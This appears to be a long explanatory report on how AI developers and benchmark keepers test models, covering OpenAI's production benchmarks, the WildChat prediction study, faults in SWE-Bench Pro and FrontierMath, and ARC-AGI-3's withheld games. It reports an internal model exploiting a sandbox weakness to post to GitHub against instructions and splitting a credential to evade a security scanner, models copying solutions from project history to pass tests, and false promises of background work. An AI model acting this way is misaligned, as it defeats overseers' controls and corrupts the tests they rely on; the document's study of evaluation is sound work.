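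The forecast still needs checking, and at present only OpenAI can do that. OpenAI also published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but reports that it could not fairly validate them because it had since changed the simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable. It says it will prioritize making validation possible for future cards. It could do so by keeping the old graders and running them once more on the new model's conversations.

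### Looking for complaints that nobody files

The customer in the kettle example complained only because the shop refused her refund. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures that users never report. Language models read past ChatGPT conversations, again only from users whose settings permit it, and pick out those in which the user's mood worsens. They then check whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

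In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without saying whether to remove only some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user came back annoyed that all their data was gone. An engineer could turn this into a test item fairly easily. The input would be the ambiguous request, and the expected behaviour would be to ask which was meant or to choose the less destructive option. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't do the work.

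Sheahan built a test of the judging models from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and human experts rated how serious each problem was. GPT-5 found more of the problems than the older models o3 and o1, and had a better balance of hits and false alarms. Sheahan does not say how common violations are in either group of conversations, so "twice as likely" could describe a large difference or a very small one.

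A user's mood is also an imperfect guide. One user became frustrated because ChatGPT's suggestions for evading a content filter did not work, while the kettle customer would have ended her conversation happy to hear that she had 30 days. Finding her case would require the shop's later records. Sheahan proposes using the results to find gaps in the Model Spec and in research, and to guide safety work, but does not describe a release test made from them. OpenAI does use explicit complaints in at least one evaluation. The hallucination chapter of the GPT-5.6 card has a section on performance in cases users flagged.

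### Tests made from a long-running model's failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes tests made from incidents inside the company. Some employees had access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods. In one incident, the model was supposed to post the results of an experiment only to the company's Slack, but the experiment's public instructions asked for them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox restricting its access, then posted the results on GitHub. In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

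OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures to provoke similar behaviour over similarly long tasks. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small number of the original situations with these safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Some readers might have rated one of these as more serious. It was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop.

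OpenAI says that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. Its account contains no test items and no numerical pass threshold, so readers cannot tell how well the model had to do before employees regained access. By September, OpenAI had gone further and made some alignment tests a condition of using Astra models widely within the company, but its account of the new controls includes no pass mark for that decision.

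### The seven claims applied to OpenAI

OpenAI's publications support some of the seven claims behind "the model passed our private tests" better than others.

- **The items exist.** OpenAI gives scores for the Production Benchmarks without saying how many conversations they contain. The rounding in the GPT-5.6 card offers a clue. All seven gore scores fit a set of 65 conversations and all seven extremism scores fit a set of 53, though larger sets could produce them too. If there are 65, Sol's decline on gore since GPT-5.5 comes from six conversations.
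- **OpenAI fixed them beforehand.** For the GPT-5.4 simulation, the researchers filed their categories, forecasts and scoring rules with a public registry, which is how readers can trace the later changes. The cards offer no such record for the Production Benchmarks.
- **They are sound.** In a separate test of factual accuracy, OpenAI reports that human reviewers and its grading model agreed on 75% of claims, and that the grader was often right when they differed. It gives no agreement rate in its descriptions of the Production Benchmarks.
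- **They are representative.** OpenAI says plainly that the Production Benchmarks are not. The simulation comes much closer for ordinary ChatGPT use, but leaves out business customers.
- **OpenAI tested this model.** The cards name each model, but OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without the filters and other safeguards that surround it in the product. The scores therefore describe something slightly different from what customers use.
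- **The score is correct.** On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health test after finding that it had set the test up wrongly. Outsiders have no means of finding a similar mistake in the Production Benchmarks.
- **OpenAI dropped no failing item.** It announces when it retires a whole test. In the Astra card, for example, it drops two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models pass nearly all of them. It does not publish a list of individual conversations that it has removed.

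OpenAI has a strong reason for withholding the conversations themselves. People who let the company use their chats to improve its models haven't necessarily agreed to have them published, and a long conversation about self-harm could identify someone even without a name. Sheahan's examples illustrate careful disclosure. She translated them, removed direct quotations and rephrased the judges' comments where necessary. Outsiders can learn what went wrong from these examples, but can't rerun them.

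OpenAI could publish the missing item counts, pass threshold and reasons for removals without revealing anything a user wrote, so privacy does not explain their absence. It can also show selected outsiders more than it shows the public. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the model evaluator METR, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. Researchers without that access can run the simulation on public conversations instead, but the results are less accurate.

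## How well public conversations predict private results: OpenAI's WildChat study

Outsiders can run OpenAI's simulation on public conversations, but without OpenAI's private data they cannot tell how far their results are from the rates in real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), ran the simulation on WildChat, a public dataset, and compared the results with OpenAI's own records. The difference is a fairly direct measure of how much accuracy outsiders lose by not having the private data.

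### WildChat and the design of the study

WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. In return, users agreed beforehand to let the creators publish their conversations for research, whereas the developer in the kettle example has to ask for consent after a complaint. The version in the study contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

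Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, removed the last reply from each, and had five newer OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write replacements. GPT-5 then judged every reply against 19 categories of failure. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and eight cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about using tools. For each model and category, the researchers compared the failure rate on WildChat with the rate in real ChatGPT use, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more private conversations per model.

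The sample size limits which failures such a test can detect. A failure that occurs in three of every 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the sample, but a rarer one will often not appear.

There were good reasons to expect poor results. The conversations were two to three years old, about 67% of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger version of WildChat with private records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat overrepresents proficient, heavy users. By the end of the period they compared, simple factual questions made up 49.2% of tasks on Copilot and 16.6% on WildChat, while requests to write text made up 11.6% on Copilot and 55.3% on WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access without an account may have attracted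 people from countries that ban ChatGPT, or people who wanted explicit material, but still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind.

### How far the estimates were from the real rates

The simplest comparison, by Williams and colleagues, covers three of the five models. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an average error would give an estimate of about 4 or 24 from WildChat, and about 6 or 18 from the private conversations.

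Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of WildChat estimates across all five models were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate.

The researchers also checked whether the failures that were common on WildChat were common in real use. Rates differed between categories by up to a factor of about 10,000. The correlation between the WildChat and real rates was 0.65, where 1 would mean that all the points lay on one rising line. The square of the correlation, about 42%, is the share of the variation in one set of rates that the other accounts for. Williams and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.91, or about 83% of the variation, using private conversations and a slightly different group of models.

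The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.2. Assuming that the researchers fitted the line to the logarithms of the rates and used WildChat as the predictor, a failure ten times as common as another on WildChat would be about 16 times as common in real use, compared with ten times if the slope were 1.

A correlation across categories is little help in judging whether a new model is better than an old one, because it may only reflect that harassment, for example, is more common than extremism in every model. Sheahan and Carroll therefore ranked the five models within each category by their WildChat rates and again by their real rates. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For comparison, swapping the first and third of five models gives a rank correlation of 0.6. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat identified the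 better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but would still lead an outsider to choose the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

### Could a pass threshold rest on WildChat?

Suppose a developer promises that a certain failure will occur in at most one in 10,000 conversations. An outsider replays 100,000 WildChat conversations and finds ten failures, which is exactly the limit. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 11 in either direction, the real rate could be anywhere from one in 110,000 to one in 900, or about nine to 1,100 failures per million conversations.

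| Failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations | Possible real rate per 100,000 | Within the promised limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 11 | Probably |
| 10 | 0.9 to 110 | Unknown |
| 110 | 10 to 1,200 | Probably not |

The outsider could be fairly confident only if the result was near the top or bottom of the table. Even the single failure in the top row is weak evidence, because chance could easily have produced none or three. WildChat could therefore help an outsider show that a developer had badly broken its promise, but showing that the developer had kept it would require a much larger sample.

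The factor of 11 covers all 19 categories together, so it is probably too pessimistic for ordinary conversation. But even the average error, a factor of 2.44, is large compared with the changes that a release decision depends on. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in the rates of harmful content from one GPT-5 model to the next, and only five were larger than that.

A threshold that compares models, such as "no worse than the previous one", would suit WildChat better than a fixed limit. If WildChat users provoke three times as much harassment as ordinary users, the estimates for both models will be three times too high, but the comparison will still be right. The 63.9% figure suggests that much of the error does not cancel this way.

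### Failures that involve tools

Sheahan and Carroll single out six categories as the most relevant to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps. The six are misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. The researchers' explanation is that such failures increasingly depend on long tasks and tools, which are largely absent from WildChat.

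The figure 37 probably reflects a few very large errors. Five models and 19 categories give 95 estimates, 30 of them for these six categories. Only about five of the 95 can be wrong by more than a factor of 11. If 37 is a ratio of ordinary averages, at least one of those five must be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Outsiders can't identify these estimates without the private rates.

WildChat did predict one failure of this kind, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which occurred at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use. The original conversations took place long before GPT-5.1 existed, so old conversations can reveal a new model's faults, at least when a short question is enough to trigger them.

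A shop's assistant is closer to the cases where WildChat works badly, since it reads a policy page and looks up orders. The study would probably also miss the kettle failure. OpenAI counts a reply as fabricating facts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue, and the reasoning of a model that misreads the 14-day limit may give no such indication. WildChat can help outsiders estimate how common some general kinds of failure are, but it can't show whether the developer fixed the faults that its customers reported.

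### Judging replies without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's judge could read the full reasoning a model produced before replying, which outsiders generally cannot see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. They must have calculated this average differently from the 37-fold figure, because six of the eight misalignment categories had the very large errors. Williams and colleagues used fewer models and found a rise from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant.

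Without the reasoning, the error changed little on average but grew about threefold for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt. An outsider can judge a threatening message from its text alone, but has less evidence when the failure depends on the model's earlier reasoning.

### Fifteen models and the agreement with Petri

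Public conversations also allow comparisons between developers, who cannot give each other their users' data. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI. Because companies permit different content, the researchers had GPT-5.4 flag any reply containing something it classed as misaligned, instead of using OpenAI's categories. They then ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 flagged their replies.

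They compared this ranking with results from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model simulates scenarios that might lead the tested model to deceive or to cooperate with harmful requests, and a judge model scores the transcripts. They took the Petri results from a chart in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic. Leike calls this kind of automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

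Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Moving one model two places would account for the difference. Comparing ranks was sensible, since *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's absolute scores change with the mix of scenarios while its relative scores remain informative. However, some points on Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they were.

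This close agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat is mostly brief, ordinary chats. The researchers offer two explanations and do not choose between them. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may reflect a general tendency that also shapes its behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

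Release dates may also partly explain why the rankings are similar. Leike says models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became more aligned during 2025. Any two tests on which newer models do better will produce similar rankings, even if they measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only five of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. Anthropic has since addressed a similar concern about Petri by handing its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

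### What outsiders can check

An outsider can repeat the public half of the study by downloading WildChat, running a released model on it and judging the replies. For the private half, OpenAI released only aggregate rates and comparisons from its users' conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat users write stories, points out that outsiders cannot verify aggregate statistics of this kind. Every figure for WildChat's accuracy therefore depends on trusting OpenAI's private rates. OpenAI filed its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a public registry beforehand, but the researchers do not report doing so for their WildChat estimates.

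Even if OpenAI reports the private rates honestly, they depend on the same judge, GPT-5, as the WildChat rates. If GPT-5 misses a certain kind of harassment, it will miss it in both sets of conversations, and the two rates could agree closely while both being too low.

The study may also underestimate the disadvantage outsiders face. OpenAI's researchers ran the models with ChatGPT's safeguards and used grading instructions that OpenAI had already tested. An outsider using the API might encounter different safeguards and would usually have to wait until the model was on sale to test it.

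*ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that auditors who make claims about real use need a sampling method or an argument that connects their test to that use. Sheahan and Carroll provide evidence of such a connection, but only for OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict other companies' results as well, because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. They encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own data. No independent replication or direct criticism of the study appears to have come out since June 2026.

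### Newer public conversations

Some of WildChat's weaknesses come from its age and short conversations, and newer collections may help. *ShareChat* (2025) describes a dataset with about 103,000 ChatGPT conversations, which average 5.3 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat. *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat and is updated weekly, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026. Its creators say that public datasets lag behind current use by six to 12 months and often leave out harmful replies, the ones safety researchers most need.

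Both collections consist of conversations that users chose to share through public links. People may be more likely to share a funny, impressive or shocking chat than one about their health or their employer. Nobody seems to have compared failure rates on either collection with private failure rates, so a newer dataset could predict them less accurately than WildChat does.

Contamination is a further risk, because Hicke and Tomlinson report that WildChat is already used to train models. A model trained on it could fail less often on WildChat but hardly improve in real use. Outsiders could notice the difference only if the developer kept publishing the private failure rates.

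## Errors in published and withheld tests: SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath

Some test items reject good answers or accept bad ones. In 2026, outside reviewers reported faults in about 30% of the published tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. That year, FrontierMath's maintainer also reported errors in 42% of the problems in that mathematics benchmark, which is almost entirely private.

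### How Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro from consecutive versions of real programs in which the later version fixed a bug or added a feature (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). A model receives the earlier version and a description of the change, and has to write the code. Its code must pass tests that the earlier version failed, without breaking anything that already worked.

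The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, in three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Codebases | Source of the code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Scores only |

The commercial part most resembles the withheld complaints in the kettle example. Scale bought access to the startups' code and says it cannot release the tasks for legal reasons. It keeps the held-out part to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The code behind the held-out tasks is on the web, so a model may have seen the solutions in training even though the tasks are secret. For both open-source parts, Scale chose projects with licences such as the GPL, which it expects to discourage developers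 from training on the code, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

People checked the tasks at several stages. Engineers set up each program so that its tests would run. Scale then ran the original programmers' solution to each task several times, dropped tasks with inconsistent results, and had reviewers remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests used.

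When Deng and colleagues removed these additions and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions that used different names or structures. Leaving out a single requirement could therefore make a task nearly impossible to pass.

### Scores on public and commercial code

The table compares nine models on the two parts for which Scale publishes scores. Scale tested the first five in 2025 with a harness called SWE-Agent, and the last four in 2026 with a simpler one called mini-swe-agent. The 2026 scores for the public part come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's current page. The 2026 scores for the commercial part come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding models. Morph copied them from Scale's private leaderboard.

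| Model | Public part | Commercial part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
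| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All nine models did worse on the commercial part. The difference is larger than sampling error would normally produce for GPT-5, Sonnet 4, GPT-5.4 and the two Muse Spark models, but chance could explain it for the other four.

The 2025 public scores come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues do not state the cost limit for the commercial runs, but Scale Labs compares them with these limited public runs. Without the limits, Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the same public tasks. Morph compares that figure with the 9.1% on commercial code, which makes the gap look about four times as large as in the table.

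Scale attributes the gap to companies' private code being harder to work with. That is plausible, since difficulty varies widely even among the public codebases. Every model scored below 10% on some of them, and some models scored above 50% on others. The two parts contain only 11 and 18 codebases, so the choice of projects could easily shift the average by several points.

Contamination would produce the same pattern by raising the public scores. The uneven losses in 2026 give this some support. Harder code should affect models of similar ability by similar amounts, yet GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Opus 4.6. But that difference has a combined margin of error of about 10 points, and it is the largest between any two of the four models. Some models may also be better at the kinds of program that startups write.

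Faulty tasks could also cause the gap. Suppose a model can solve 33% of sound tasks in both parts. If 30% of the public tasks and 45% of the commercial tasks reject every answer, the model will score 23% on the public part and 18% on the commercial part. Those scores are almost exactly Opus 4.1's results, and they don't require any difference in the code or any contamination.

The held-out part could help separate these explanations. If models scored as well on it as on the public part, familiarity with the published tasks could not explain much of the gap. Scale says it will not put results from the held-out part on its public leaderboards.

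### OpenAI's audit of the public part

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which had become unreliable. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

OpenAI began with an automated filter that analysed each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code examined each task, and could run the tests and investigate why models had failed. They repeated this several times before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public part. In the other, five experienced software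 engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** demand details that the instructions never mention. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index*, a collection of difficult tasks from many benchmarks, gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro in which the tests require a particular format for log messages.
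- **Underspecified instructions** leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- **Misleading instructions** point to the wrong behaviour. In a task from the music server Navidrome, according to a report that Morph cites, the instructions require a function to return an empty value and the test requires it to return a value with the ID "1".

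The 30% estimate could be too low, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the deeper review. Low-coverage tests are especially easy to miss, since a model that passes them raises little suspicion. The engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. The estimate could also be too high. The engineers knew they were reviewing suspect tasks, and OpenAI does not state how many of the five had to agree before it counted a task as broken.

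OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. Morph lists self-reported scores of 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But others had found similar problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant reports checking the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, reported in May 2026 that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. These figures measure different things, but all suggest that many tasks are faulty.

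### How a model can score 80.3%

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

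Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The engineers' 9.4% figure for low coverage corresponds to about 69 tasks. A model that passed all of those and every sound task would have 551 passes, or 75.4%. It would still need 36 more passes on tasks with some other fault.

A model can sometimes pass an overly strict test by guessing. If the test requires a function name that most programmers would choose, a capable model will often choose it too. A model can also pass by remembering the problem. In February, OpenAI found that models that had seen SWE-bench Verified's problems in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests, because they already had the missing information. A faulty item can therefore favor a contaminated model over an equally able one that has never seen the solution.

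Models have also looked up answers during the test. Each task's software package included the project's full history, where a model could find the original programmers' solution. A March 2026 report cited by Morph found that Opus 4.6 did this in 21% of 100 tasks when run in mini-swe-agent. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the programming tool maker Cursor found that many successful runs had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web, and that scores fell when it blocked both. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark for this reason before OpenAI's audit appeared.

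A model can pass even a badly broken task by copying the original solution, because Scale included only tasks whose original solution passes the tests. In the Navidrome example, a model passes if it copies the original code but fails if it follows the instructions.

This weakness may also have inflated the 2026 public scores in the table, since those models ran in mini-swe-agent. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said which version it used. A model could not have found solutions to the commercial tasks on the web, but the history might have been available in those tasks too.

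Changes in the harness account for part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The 23.3% figure matches GPT-5's result on an earlier version of Scale AI's benchmark page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, and comes from a run with the 50-turn and $2 limits. GPT-5 scored 41.8% with a higher reasoning setting and without those limits. The best score in Scale's own runs is 61.5%. Higher scores come from developers, who use their own harnesses.

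A pass threshold on such a suite can favor a model that copies answers over one that solves more tasks honestly. Suppose a developer required 75% on the public part before release, but the tests for 30% of its tasks rejected every honest solution. A model that solved every sound task would score 70% and fail. A model that solved 80% of the sound tasks and copied the answers to two-thirds of the broken ones would score 76% and pass.

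### Scale's second version

In October 2026, the benchmark's page did not mention OpenAI's audit, but Scale had already replaced the public tasks. Morph reports that Scale released a second version on 22 September with 642 validated tasks from the same number of codebases. Models now work offline, and a fresh copy of the system grades their code, which should prevent them from fetching solutions from the web.

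The new version has 89 fewer tasks than the old one, but OpenAI's reviewers considered 200 or 249 broken. Scale may have repaired the others or disagreed about them. Scale reports that the original solutions pass all 642 tasks, but this doesn't address the main complaint, that tests are too strict, because an overly strict test also accepts the solution it was written for. Checking whether a test is fair requires writing a different correct solution and seeing whether it passes.

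OpenAI audited only the public tasks, and the second version replaces only those. The commercial tasks came from the same process of extracting changes, adding requirements and checking tests, so they probably contain some of the same faults. They could have fewer faults than the public tasks, or more if startups write fewer tests or document their changes less carefully. An outsider who suspects a fault in a public task can inspect it, as the person who reported the Navidrome task did, but only Scale and people it gives access to can inspect the 276 commercial tasks.

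### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by mathematicians and kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model must submit a short program that returns the answer, so grading is automatic. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and the 43 hardest in Tier 4.

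Epoch has published only 12 problems, and its reported scores normally cover only the private ones. It publishes the details of its test harness, including the prompt, code and limits. A model may use up to a million tokens (pieces of text) and must submit its answer once it has used 660,000. Epoch also recommends reading its records of models' attempts at the public problems to understand the test. Outsiders can therefore examine how Epoch tests a model, but they can't see most of the problems.

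OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This weakens the case for treating the private scores as a fair comparison between companies, because no other developer could study those problems, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on them. Comparing scores only on problems that no developer has seen would avoid this difficulty.

### Epoch's correction

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1-4. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after people had checked the flagged problems. On 12 June it released the second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

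| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The errors stood for more than 15 months in Tiers 1–3 and more than 11 months in Tier 4 before the correction, going by the completion dates on the reference site systems-analysis.ru (28 February 2025 and 30 June 2025). Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but their review did not prevent the errors.

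An error of this kind can make a correct answer count as wrong. If every faulty problem in the original Tier 4 had this effect, a model that solved all 50 correctly would have scored 62%. Epoch's correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website. This would be expected if the errors had lowered all the strong models' scores by about the same amount. SWE-Bench Pro's faults are more likely to distort a ranking, because only some models look up or remember the expected solution.

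Correcting a test can raise scores even if the models haven't improved, so old and new results are comparable only if the keeper reruns the older models on the corrected version. Epoch kept the first version available and published the number of corrections and removals in each tier. Readers can see how much of the test changed, but they cannot check the individual corrections.

### Who looks for faults, and where

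SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were still faulty after several human checks. Publication allowed others to find the faults those checks had missed, but it did not ensure that anyone corrected them. The LessWrong participant reported the problems on Scale's repository and says nobody replied. The benchmark's second version came out about a year after the first, and FrontierMath's errors lasted not much longer than that in private.

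Epoch's review shows that an organization can find errors in the tests it withholds without outside help. Outsiders cannot check Epoch's 42% figure or tell how many errors remain. The two benchmarks also do not show whether private tests contain more errors than public ones, because they cover different subjects and a "broken" programming task is not the same as a mathematics problem with an error.

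AI is making reviews of this kind cheaper. Both OpenAI and Epoch used it to search for suspect items, and OpenAI says models can now find faults that were previously too expensive to look for. A developer with a few hundred withheld complaints could have several agents examine each one, then ask people to confirm what the agents found.

A developer that checks only its own model's failures will find the mistakes that lowered its score and miss the ones that raised it. Items that models keep failing are still a sensible place to start. Terminal-Bench took the hardest candidates from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected roughly a third of them as broken. In the earlier example, the model passed 32 of the 40 withheld complaints. If the developer reviews the eight failures and removes two as broken, the score rises from 80% to 84%. But if two of the 32 passes were also undeserved, because the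 grader missed a false promise of a refund, reviewing the passes as well would bring the score down to 79%.

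## Who keeps the withheld tests: ARC Prize, MLCommons and Iterate.ai

A developer that keeps its own withheld tests also decides which items are broken, how often to run the tests and what to publish. An outside organization could make those decisions instead, but every keeper has its own interests. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that accepts donations from companies it tests, MLCommons is an association governed by companies and academics, and Iterate.ai competes with some of the companies it ranks.

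### ARC-AGI-3's three sets

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games that test whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides 135 games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Demonstration |
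| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and developers' servers during a test | Scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | A very limited number of partners | ARC Prize's competition |

ARC Prize deliberately made the public games unrepresentative of the private ones. The public games are easier, and the private games use rules that mostly don't appear in them. ARC Prize chose this design because it believes the similarity between public and private puzzles in two earlier versions let developers train for the private ones. A developer could have a model write puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. After millions of repetitions, few private puzzles would be new to the model.

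ARC Prize cites as evidence the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, as ARC puzzles do. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show that Google trained it on manufactured puzzles.

With this design, a public score is very weak evidence of performance on the private games. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions, and it keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. A developer with 300 easy public tests and 40 withheld complaints could likewise treat the public tests as a demonstration and apply its pass threshold only to the complaints. That would keep the easy tests from hiding failures, but outsiders couldn't reproduce any of the score that counted.

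### Checking for leaks

Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the companies it is testing. Sealed hardware might avoid this. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain any data, acknowledges that some games may leak anyway, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

ARC Prize also compares models' public and semi-private scores. When the public tasks are easier, models score higher on them. A leak of the semi-private tasks would raise the lower score, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak.

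This check is problematic for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the technical paper describes them as easier. If the policy is right, a leak would widen the gap between the two scores. The gap also closes when a model approaches 100% on both sets, whether or not anything has leaked. Outsiders could at least find out which set is harder for a particular model by testing it on the public games with ARC Prize's open-source software and comparing the result with its published semi-private score.

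### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how efficiently it plays. For each level the model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the model took, then squares the result. If the human took 10 actions, a model that took 20 gets 25% credit, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean a model finished 62.7% of the games.

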